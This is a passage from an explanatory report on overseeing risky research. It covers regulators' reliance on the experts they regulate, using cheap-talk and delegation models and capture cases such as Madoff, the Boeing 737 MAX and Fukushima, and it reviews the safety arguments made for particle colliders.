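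Even a sound method can mislead people who apply it in the wrong place. The Pakistani officials learned to value randomized trials and to distrust correlations, which is good advice for choosing between deworming and computer labs. But nobody can run a randomized trial of pandemics. Evidence about laboratory leaks comes from accident records, and evidence about colliders comes from theory and astronomy. An official who had learned the lesson too well might dismiss all of this as weak and conclude that nobody had shown any danger. A course for regulators of risky research would have to teach them what to do when the best kind of evidence cannot exist. (It should also leave their concern for other people intact. In Pakistan it did, judging by how many officials chose to visit an orphanage or teach in a poor school. Markus Goldstein, who summarized the study in the World Bank's *What happens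 when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, jokes that they weren't reading a book by University of Chicago economists.)

Written guidance for judges raises the same problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the education and research agency of the federal courts, publishes the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* with the National Academies. Its chapters introduce subjects such as statistics, epidemiology and toxicology, which a judge can look up when a case requires it. This suits judges who rarely see the same science twice, and it requires less work than a two-week course. No published experiment seems to have tested whether judges who use the manual make better rulings.

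A fourth edition replaced the 2011 version at the end of December 2025 and included a new chapter on climate science. A group of Republican state attorneys general complained that the chapter took sides on questions before the courts, and in February 2026 the Center removed it from its edition. The complaint had some merit, because the parties to a case can't cross-examine the people who wrote a manual that the judge reads in private. But attorneys general are often parties themselves, and if litigants can get a chapter removed by complaining, judges will get the least help with the most disputed science. Virologists or their critics would probably object to a chapter on gain-of-function research too, depending on who wrote it.

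### The missing experiment

None of these studies asked anyone to decide whether a potentially catastrophic experiment should go ahead. Antitrust judges and budget officials make many similar decisions, and others can sometimes see how they turned out. But the outcome of a collider case is almost no evidence of whether the ruling was wise, since even a reckless approval will nearly always end without a disaster. Researchers therefore cannot rely on real results and would have to build cases in which they already know which safety arguments are bad, as Kovera and McAuliff did with psychology.

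A randomized trial could test whether training improves the decisions of judges, agency officials and lay members of biosafety committees. Half, chosen by lottery, would take a course on small probabilities and the common errors in risk assessments. The others would take an equally long and demanding course on an unrelated subject, such as legal writing. Some months later, everyone would decide whether to allow a series of invented experiments. Each application would have two versions, one with a sound safety assessment and one with a planted flaw.

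One flaw might be in the risk assessment for a laboratory with two safety barriers, each of which fails once in 1,000 years. The assessor multiplies the two probabilities and concludes that both barriers will fail in the same year only once in a million years. But both need electricity, and a power cut disables them together about once in 1,000 years, so the real risk is about a thousand times higher than the assessor's estimate. Someone who knows no virology could spot this error if they were in the habit of asking whether two failures could have the same cause.

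The researchers would need to look at approvals and refusals together. The table shows two results that the course might produce.

| Group | Refuses flawed applications | Refuses sound applications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Trained group, if the course only makes people stricter | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Trained group, if the course makes people more discerning | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

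The difference in the last column shows whether participants became better at telling good assessments from bad ones. Counting only the flawed applications would make both results look like successes. If each person judged one sound and one flawed application, a trial with about 170 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 20 to 40 points. Such a trial would be larger than the Pakistani ones but quite feasible.

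Two additions would make the experiment more useful. Scientists who do gain-of-function research could teach the course to some participants, and critics of that research could teach the same syllabus to others. If the two groups approved sound applications at different rates, the teachers' views would have affected the decisions. Some participants could also question an independent expert before deciding. Posner wanted lawyers who could work with experts, and training may help mainly by helping people ask experts better questions.

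The experiment would still test participants only on flaws its designers knew how to plant. Participants might learn to catch a bad calculation about power cuts and still approve research whose danger came from physics or biology that nobody yet understood.

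## Does relying on the regulated for expertise distort decisions?

Even well-trained officials learn most of what they know about an experiment from the people who want to run it. Tai (2019) points out in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that an industry produces useful information while trying to sway its regulator, and that the hope of swaying the regulator makes the effort worthwhile. A regulator therefore loses much of what a laboratory knows if it shuts the laboratory out, but listening means having to work out how much to believe.

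### What an interested adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of this problem. An informed party sends a message to an uninformed one, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message affects them only through that decision, nobody can check it, and both parties know how far their interests differ.

Suppose a regulator has to decide how much freedom to give a laboratory, on a scale from 0 (no work allowed) to 1 (no restrictions). The right level depends on how dangerous the organism is, which only the laboratory knows. As far as the regulator can tell, every level is equally likely to be right. The laboratory always wants 0.1 more than the right level, and the regulator knows this.

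If the regulator believed exact figures, the laboratory would overstate them by 0.1. If the regulator then subtracted 0.1, the laboratory would add 0.2, and so on, until exact figures were useless to the regulator.

A vaguer message can survive. Let the laboratory say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some level *x*. On hearing "low", the regulator chooses the middle of the range from 0 to *x*. On hearing "high", it chooses the middle of the range from *x* to 1. A laboratory exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two results, so the level it wants, *x* + 0.1, has to lie halfway between them:

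*x* + 0.1 = ½ × [*x*/2 + (*x* + 1)/2]

This gives *x* = 0.3, and the regulator chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) contains the same calculation. A laboratory whose right level is 0.2 would like 0.3. It tells the truth and gets 0.15, because lying would get it 0.65, which is further from 0.3. The messages are too vague for the laboratory to exaggerate by just a little, so it has no reason to lie. Three credible messages would require a bias below about 0.083.

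For a bias of *b*, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2*b*, so it reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or above, every laboratory would say "high", so the regulator learns nothing from the answer.

In the example, "low" narrows the right level down to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. This is because, as Alonso and Matouschek (2004) explain in *Relational Delegation*, an adviser who always wants more is less believable the more it asks for. So a virologist who says an experiment needs tight containment is giving better evidence than one who says it doesn't.

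The regulator's decisions in this model also aren't biased toward what the laboratory wants. It chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average right level. It still makes large mistakes in both directions because it lacks information.

A second adviser can help. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a decision-maker who follows two informed advisers when their reports agree and otherwise chooses something both dislike. Neither adviser then gains by lying if the other tells the truth. But both must know the truth, and they must not coordinate their reports, which is hard to ensure in a field whose few dozen members attend the same conferences.

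### When to let the laboratory decide

A regulator could also let the experts it regulates make the decision instead of asking them for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating is better than asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty.

To see this in the example, measure the cost of a mistake as the square of the gap between the decision and the right level. If the laboratory decides, it is always off by 0.1, which costs 0.01. If the regulator decides on the laboratory's advice, the average cost is

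(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

The same calculation for other biases gives the following costs.

| Laboratory's bias | Laboratory decides | Regulator decides, using any credible advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.083 |

When the laboratory's interests are close to the regulator's, the small, constant excess in the laboratory's decisions does less harm than the loss of information when it reports to the regulator. The two columns cross at a bias of about 0.29, and below that point the regulator does better to let the laboratory decide. This holds even between 0.25 and 0.29, where the regulator can't rely on anything the laboratory says.

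Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because people who expect to be overruled shape their proposals to avoid it, so some of their knowledge goes unused. The finding is awkward for regulators, since almost all oversight of research includes a veto.

Alonso and Matouschek defend a compromise many companies use, in which a manager may approve investments up to a certain size and superiors decide on anything larger. They show that such a limit is usually best when the parties' interests are close and the decision-maker deals with such requests repeatedly. In the example, letting the laboratory choose any level up to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.01 to about 0.0087. Biosafety oversight already resembles this, because local committees approve routine work themselves but need NIH's agreement for some of the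 most dangerous work.

### When one kind of mistake is a catastrophe

Squared error penalizes too much freedom and too little equally, which describes pandemic research poorly. In the next table, we assume that excess freedom harms the public 10 or 100 times as much as an equal amount of excess restriction. The laboratory still wants 0.1 more freedom than would be right if the danger were known.

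| Cost of excess freedom, relative to excess restriction | Laboratory decides | Laboratory decides up to the best limit | Regulator decides, using any credible advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.01 | 0.0087 (limit 0.90) | 0.031 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.072 (limit 0.68) | 0.17 |
| 100 times | 1.00 | 0.28 (limit 0.09) | 0.28 |

When excess freedom does 10 times as much harm as excess restriction, delegation still comfortably outperforms advice. This is partly because a cautious regulator's preferences are further from the laboratory's, which makes the laboratory's advice less credible. Full delegation becomes worse than the regulator deciding alone once excess freedom does about 23 times as much harm. At 100 times, the best limit is so low that every laboratory chooses to go right up to it, so the limit acts as a fixed rule, much like a ban, and uses none of the laboratory's knowledge.

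A pandemic is surely more than 23 times as bad as an equally large mistake in the other direction, which might delay a paper or slow a vaccine. But most biological experiments couldn't cause a pandemic, and for those the argument for trusting the laboratory is strong. It is hard to tell which experiments could cause one, and the laboratory's advice is biased on that question too.

### Honest dependence can look like capture

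Many regulators approve or reject a project rather than choose a level on a scale, and this changes the result. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) models a decision-maker who has no information of its own and relies on an adviser biased toward approval. If the bias is small, the decision-maker does best to follow every recommendation, so keeping formal authority makes no difference. As the bias grows, more bad projects go ahead, until the decision-maker ignores the advice.

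Suppose half of all proposed experiments are safe. A safe one brings the public a benefit of 1 and a dangerous one costs it 3. The laboratory shares these gains and losses but gets an extra 1, in papers and grants, from each safe experiment. The evidence is a score between 0 and 1, and safe experiments tend to score higher. (The chance of a given score is proportional to the score for a safe experiment, and to 1 minus the score for a dangerous one.)

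A regulator able to read the evidence would require a score of 0.75. It would approve 44 percent of the safe experiments and 6 percent of the dangerous ones, for an average gain of 0.125 per proposal. The laboratory recommends anything that scores above 0.6. If the regulator follows its advice, it approves 64 percent of the safe experiments and 16 percent of the dangerous ones, for an average gain of 0.08. Refusing everything would gain nothing, so an honest regulator approves whatever the laboratory recommends, even though this lets through more than twice as many dangerous experiments as it would if it could read the evidence itself. If the laboratory's extra gain rose above 2, the regulator would do better to refuse everything.

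Even this example makes laboratories' incentives look better than they are, because it assumes that laboratories suffer as much as the public when an experiment goes wrong. A laboratory that caused a pandemic would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, argues that when a field is too complex for the government to regulate without the industry's knowledge, policy tends to move toward what the industry wants, even if nobody has bribed an official or offered one a job. McCarty was writing about finance after the 2007 crisis, when many reformers wanted to leave the banks intact and give more power to the agencies that supervised them. Those powers do little good if an agency can't interpret the information it gets. Weber (2012), in *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, uses the phrase "complexity capture" for the similar problem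 of regulators who act in good faith but depend on the industry for information.

Competition between firms may not make regulators less dependent on them for expertise. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) cites a model in which firms know more than the policymaker about the harm a new technology could do, and that knowledge becomes harder to get from them as competition increases.

If McCarty is right, rules against gifts and against taking industry jobs won't fix the problem, because honest officials would make the same decisions. Regulators would instead need expertise that doesn't come from the industry. But an official who does hope for an industry job can always claim, plausibly, to have relied honestly on the experts. Three well-documented failures show how hard it can be to tell honest reliance from capture. Each led to an official inquiry because it ended in disaster, so these cases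 can show how reliance on the regulated fails, but not how often.

### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, paid earlier investors with new investors' money for many years while reporting trades that never took place. When he confessed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious. H. David Kotz, then the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's business since 1992. It had carried out three examinations and two investigations without properly checking whether he was trading.

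Ignorance explains much of the SEC's failure to catch Madoff's fraud. The agency staffed one examination with lawyers who, according to one of them, knew more about general litigation than about trading shares and options. Officials looked mainly for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders), partly because their staff knew how to find it. In 2005 Harry Markopolos, who had managed similar investments, sent the agency a list of about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff's strategy would have required more options than the market contained. The lawyer who did most of the work on the resulting investigation had joined the SEC 19 months earlier, and the team did not grasp how strong his analysis was.

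But catching Madoff didn't require understanding options. American brokers hold most of their shares through a central depository, and one inquiry there would have exposed the fraud. In early 2005, a single client's statement showed about $2.5 billion in large-company shares, while Madoff's account at the depository held less than $18 million of them. Madoff gave investigators the account number in 2006 and later said he had expected to be caught within days. Examiners in an earlier case had drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. SEC staff in Washington and New York also examined the firm at the same time without telling each other, and learned of the overlap from Madoff.

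The SEC missed Madoff's fraud because its staff were inexperienced and habitually asked Madoff himself to explain the doubts about him. Kotz looked for corrupt motives and found no evidence that anyone at the SEC had an improper financial tie to Madoff or that senior officials had interfered. Madoff's reputation may still have helped him, as he had once chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange and had advised the SEC. The agency had enough authority to investigate, since it could have demanded records from Madoff and from the firms he claimed to trade with.

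Afterwards, the SEC created specialized enforcement units and an office to sort tips, and hired more people who had worked in trading and risk management. It also required many investment advisers who control their clients' money to accept surprise checks by an independent accountant. Congress added rewards for whistleblowers in 2010. The accountant's check seems best suited to what went wrong, because it works even if the examiner doesn't understand the strategy.

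### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees check on its behalf that new designs meet its safety rules. By the time it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, it had handed most of the detailed certification work to Boeing. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did these checks.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

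During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds but did not properly update the safety documents it gave the FAA. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

Much of this ignorance was Boeing's doing. The House transportation committee, which published its findings in September 2020, reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot had called the result catastrophic, and Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the system. (A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.)

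Boeing also wanted MCAS to look like a minor change because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if MAX pilots needed simulator training. The Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking depended on Boeing for their pay. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of those who replied saw potential for undue pressure on them.

Missing information doesn't explain all of the FAA's mistakes. The committee documented other cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. Managers let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, trusting that a warning to pilots would be enough in the meantime. They misjudged this even though they had a fairly good estimate of the danger. The FAA could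 also legally take back any task it had delegated, although Congress had spent years pressing it to delegate more.

The delegation model leaves out that a company's bias can vary from one decision to another, as it did in this case. Boeing did not want its planes to crash, and for decades flying had become steadily safer while the FAA delegated much of its work to manufacturers. The bias was probably small on most questions, as Dessein's argument requires, but it was large on pilot training, where a mistake could kill hundreds of people. A regulator that delegates a whole job because the conflict of interest is small on average may therefore also delegate a decision where the conflict is large.

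A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. It also penalizes managers who interfere with employees doing the FAA's work, and limits how much the FAA can delegate the review of critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions behind them. The FAA had already taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, in alternate weeks.

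### Japan's nuclear regulator

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament and led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

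The regulators depended on the industry for knowledge. The commission thought their lack of expertise had led to capture, because the companies knew more and could get rules weakened or delayed. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the site, far above the height the plant could withstand, but it gave the regulator that figure only four days before the disaster.

Japan's nuclear regulator knew enough to act before the 2011 Fukushima accident. It had been aware since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant buildings could knock out all the power, but it had not made TEPCO, the plant's operator, do anything about it. In the early 1990s another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, told power companies that they didn't need to plan for a long loss of all electricity, and then asked them to write the justification. The commission asked for the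 companies' reasons only after it had decided, which suggests that it wasn't depending on their expertise to make the decision.

Weak authority made matters worse, because Japanese law left preparations for severe accidents to the companies and gave the regulator no clear power to make old reactors meet new standards. Officials also had their own reasons to avoid stricter rules, which would have implied that plants they had already approved were unsafe and might have helped people who were suing to close them. A separate inquiry appointed by the government put more weight on a shared belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. That belief could have made officials complacent without any pressure from TEPCO, though TEPCO also had good reason to encourage it.

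In September 2012, Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and restricted staff transfers back to that ministry. New rules made severe-accident measures compulsory and applied new standards to old reactors. The authority later absorbed an organization of technical specialists to strengthen its expertise. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

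### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people blame capture for almost every regulatory failure and seldom prove it. They consider capture plausible in the case of the SEC, which missed frauds while its staff were moving back and forth between Washington and Wall Street. They compare this kind of evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would make the son a suspect but wouldn't be enough to convict him.

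Scholars have also been careless with evidence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. Historians and political scientists have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

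- what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that others could prove them wrong
- a shift in policy away from that and toward the industry's interest
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift

They admit that this standard will miss some real cases, because intentions are hard to prove, but they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. That may be less true of research that could cause a catastrophe, where a regulator's leniency can go unnoticed for decades and then matter enormously. Weaker evidence might justify an independent audit, even if it isn't enough to condemn an agency.

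By this standard, Kotz's findings don't support a charge of capture at the SEC, because Madoff lied to the agency but did not change its policy. The FAA case is stronger, because Boeing acted deliberately and FAA managers overruled their own experts in its favor. Japan comes closest to meeting the standard, but officials there also had their own reasons for inaction, so a charge of capture would still require evidence that industry pressure caused it.

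Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, where the industry's influence does harm but the regulation is still worth having. Even if Boeing had captured the FAA, few passengers would want to fly without an aviation regulator. People who skip this distinction tend to treat any capture as a reason to deregulate. In *Law Proofing the Future*, for instance, Dickinson (2026) counts the risk of capture among the reasons to rely on general law and the courts instead of new rules for each technology. That may be sensible for ordinary harms, but liability is a weak deterrent to research that could cause a pandemic.

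How officials treat good information from people they don't regulate is a better way to tell capture from honest reliance than their record of decisions. A regulator that follows every recommendation and approves too many dangerous experiments may be doing the best it can with what it knows, as in the yes-or-no example. But officials who were only ignorant should welcome good information and sometimes change their minds, so ignorance is a poor excuse if they ignore it or arrange not to receive it. This test counts against the FAA managers who overruled their engineers. It is less clear for the SEC, whose staff ignored Markopolos partly because they couldn't follow his argument, so an investigator also has to ask whether the officials understood the information they had.

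Documents can show whether the industry asked for a change before officials made it, and how it worded the request. Comparing officials can also help. If officials who later took jobs in the industry were more lenient than colleagues who handled similar cases with the same information, lack of expertise can't explain the difference.

For risky research, the American policy of July 2026 could produce some of this evidence through its audits of projects that scientists have declared not dangerous. The federal review body could choose those files at random and send them to reviewers who had no ties to the field and hadn't seen the scientists' answers. The rate of disagreement would give only a rough measure of how far reliance on applicants distorts the sorting, because the policy's definition of dangerous research is vague enough for honest people to disagree. Funding officials could then receive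 the reviewers' reasons for a random half of the disputed projects. If the officials reversed many more of their decisions in that half than in the other, they had probably been relying on the applicants in good faith. If the reviewers' reasons were clear but made no difference, the officials' decisions would need further investigation.

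## Can experts be trusted to estimate the risks of their own work?

A regulator who relies on a laboratory's advice can be misled even if the scientists are honest, because they may misjudge the risk of their own experiment. If the disaster is so unlikely that it has never happened, nobody may notice the mistake. Particle colliders provide unusually well-documented examples. Physicists published their safety calculations, other physicists criticized them, and some of the first group then changed what they had written.

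### What the colliders might have made

The strangelet scare began in 1999, Johnson recounts, when Walter Wagner, who later sued in Hawaii, wrote to *Scientific American* about the danger of black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not a credible risk, but mentioned strangelets as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility." He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible," but the press took up the idea anyway. Wilczek became one of the four physicists who wrote Brookhaven's safety review.

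*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to survive for a while, the collider would have to be able to make such lumps, and they would have to carry a negative charge. The charge matters because a negative lump would attract atomic nuclei and might absorb them, while a positive one would surround itself with electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. Experts thought each condition unlikely.

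The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was black holes. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the energy of one proton collision with that of two colliding mosquitoes. Under Einstein's theory, gravity between such tiny particles is far too weak to form a black hole. Some speculative theories add extra dimensions, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances. Even then, physicists expect a black hole this small to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had directly observed this radiation, and a black hole that did not evaporate might settle inside the Earth and grow.

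### The argument from cosmic rays

Physicists' main evidence of safety came from cosmic rays, which are fast particles and atomic nuclei from space. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its surface directly. Jaffe and colleagues calculate that energetic iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times, while Brookhaven planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets that came to rest on the Moon, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

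These numbers make the comparison look more exact than it is. Brookhaven would use gold instead of iron, and much higher energies than the minimum in that count. Also, two nuclei that meet head-on in a collider can leave debris that hardly moves, whereas a cosmic ray that hits the stationary Moon sends debris onward at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up when it hit other nuclei, so the Moon could have survived even if a slow strangelet from a collider would be deadly.

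Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a natural process that avoids this problem. Cosmic rays occasionally hit each other head-on in space. Any slow strangelets they made would drift in the surrounding gas until it formed a star, which they would then destroy in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has only about five supernovae in a thousand years. From this the three physicists, all at CERN, calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, that gives

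10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 500 million a year

This argument has a gap too. Jaffe and colleagues point out that a strangelet might decay before it could become part of a star, yet last long enough to do harm at a collider.

### The published limits and their revision

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) compares the risk limits given by the CERN and Brookhaven teams. The CERN team's limit of 1 in 500 million a year becomes 1 in 50 million over the ten years that Brookhaven planned to run. The CERN team also gave a weaker limit, 1 in 500,000 over ten years, for a slow disaster that might take up to a billion years to destroy the Earth. The Brookhaven team gave three limits, depending on what it assumed about strangelets.

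| Brookhaven team's assumptions | First version, over ten years | Revised version, over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Most favorable | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Intermediate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Least favorable | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The Brookhaven figure of 1 in 500,000 therefore covers the whole ten-year run and corresponds to about 1 in 5 million a year.

The team's refined calculations improved every limit tenfold in the revision, but the change in wording was more important. In the first version, the team had written that even limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent objected, the team removed that claim, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

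Kent later guessed how four distinguished physicists could have been comfortable with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. If a disaster at Brookhaven were almost certain, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. Its survival may have seemed like overwhelming evidence of safety to them, but it rules out only a nearly certain disaster. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have survived with probability e⁻¹, or 37 percent, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

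The CERN team made a similar mistake when it concluded that Brookhaven could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were 1 in 500 million a year, running for that long would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

As Kent understood it, the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt to get approval again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still linked to the uncorrected review. Kent also mistakenly doubled the Brookhaven team's least favorable limit. He corrected the error in 2015, after Johnson queried his figures.

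### How small a risk is small enough

Kent objected mainly to what the physicists considered an acceptable risk. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. Brookhaven's least favorable limit on that chance means 60,000. Kent thought nobody would have authorized a collider certain to kill 120 bystanders, and that a risk with the same expected toll is at least as bad. Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN team, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

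De Rújula had a point if he meant that 120 was not a forecast. Kent himself stresses that the limits show only how large the risk could be without contradicting the astronomical evidence, and that the risk is zero if current theory is right. But the CERN team had presented its limit as reassuring in itself. To judge whether that limit is low enough, a reader has to consider how bad it would be if the true risk were that high.

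Kent took as his benchmark British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below 1 in a million. The same standard applied to 6 billion people allows a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 1 in a million billion. Counting everyone who might live over the next billion years lowers it to about 10⁻²². Neither team's upper limits on the risk were nearly as low as either figure. Kent accepts that the benefits of research might justify a looser standard and that his own may strike people as utopian, but he argues that more theoretical work and cautious early runs could have made the limits much lower.

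Some people at CERN and Brookhaven compared the collider with asteroids, which have perhaps a 1 in a billion chance of wiping out humanity each year, and suggested that a smaller man-made risk might be acceptable. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that everyone dies of something.

Scientists have sometimes set the acceptable risk casually. In a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicists' analysis gave strong reasons why a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, but it contained no such probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested decades later that Compton had made the figure up.

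### How the later safety case dealt with the gaps

CERN's assessors again counted cosmic rays to judge the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. Ellis and colleagues estimated that cosmic rays have already put the Earth through the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's complete research programs. This count alone doesn't solve the problem of speed, because a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth while a slow one made by the collider stayed inside. Johnson describes Ellis and his four colleagues as CERN employees, but their paper's title page lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow.

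Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, granted their critics one assumption after another. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, then considered what would happen if they didn't. Most would start with an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped any that cosmic rays produced, and both still exist. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole could lose its charge without also evaporating, but they allowed for that too. A neutral black hole could escape from the Earth, but a white dwarf or a neutron star is dense enough to stop it.

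They then assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a dense star. The outcome depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger:

- If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole would grow too slowly to do serious damage before the Sun dies.
- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

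The two ranges overlap, so there is no distance at which the stars would survive but the Earth would be in danger. The ranges would still overlap if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten.

Ellis and colleagues could use results from Brookhaven itself to assess the risk from strangelets. The Brookhaven team had assumed that collisions between iron nuclei resemble those between gold nuclei, and that some strangelets from cosmic rays would be slow enough to survive. Later measurements with copper nuclei, which are similar to iron, supported both assumptions. The collisions also reached more than a trillion degrees, which makes a strangelet about as likely to form as an ice cube in a furnace. This is good evidence about the next collider's safety, but physicists got it by running the machine whose safety had been in doubt.

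Distant stars are also better evidence than the Earth. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often planets are destroyed. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The survival of white dwarfs doesn't have this problem, because people would still be here to notice if they kept disappearing.

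Tegmark and Bostrom also offered a correction. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilizations would live on planets much older than the Earth, and from this they put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion a year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction was mistaken. For most of the catastrophes they discussed, the danger begins only once a planet exists, so a planet's chance of surviving to a given age doesn't depend on when it formed. The date of the Earth's formation is therefore not evidence about the risk.

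### When the argument itself may be wrong

Errors like these are the subject of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), *Probing the Improbable*. They argue that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

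As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a safety report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. The report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 100,000. Then

P(disaster) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/100,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 11 in a billion

About ten of those eleven parts come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering the calculated risk to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total. Checking the argument again, or finding another argument, would help much more.

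The next table extends the illustration, on the assumption that the risk stays at 1 in a billion as long as at least one argument is sound.

| Safety case | Chance that every argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a billion |
| Two arguments, where a tenth of the flaws in one also ruin the other | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a billion |
| Two fully independent arguments | 1 in 1 million | 1 in a billion |

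Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments. However, those arguments are not fully independent, because they all rely on parts of the same physics.

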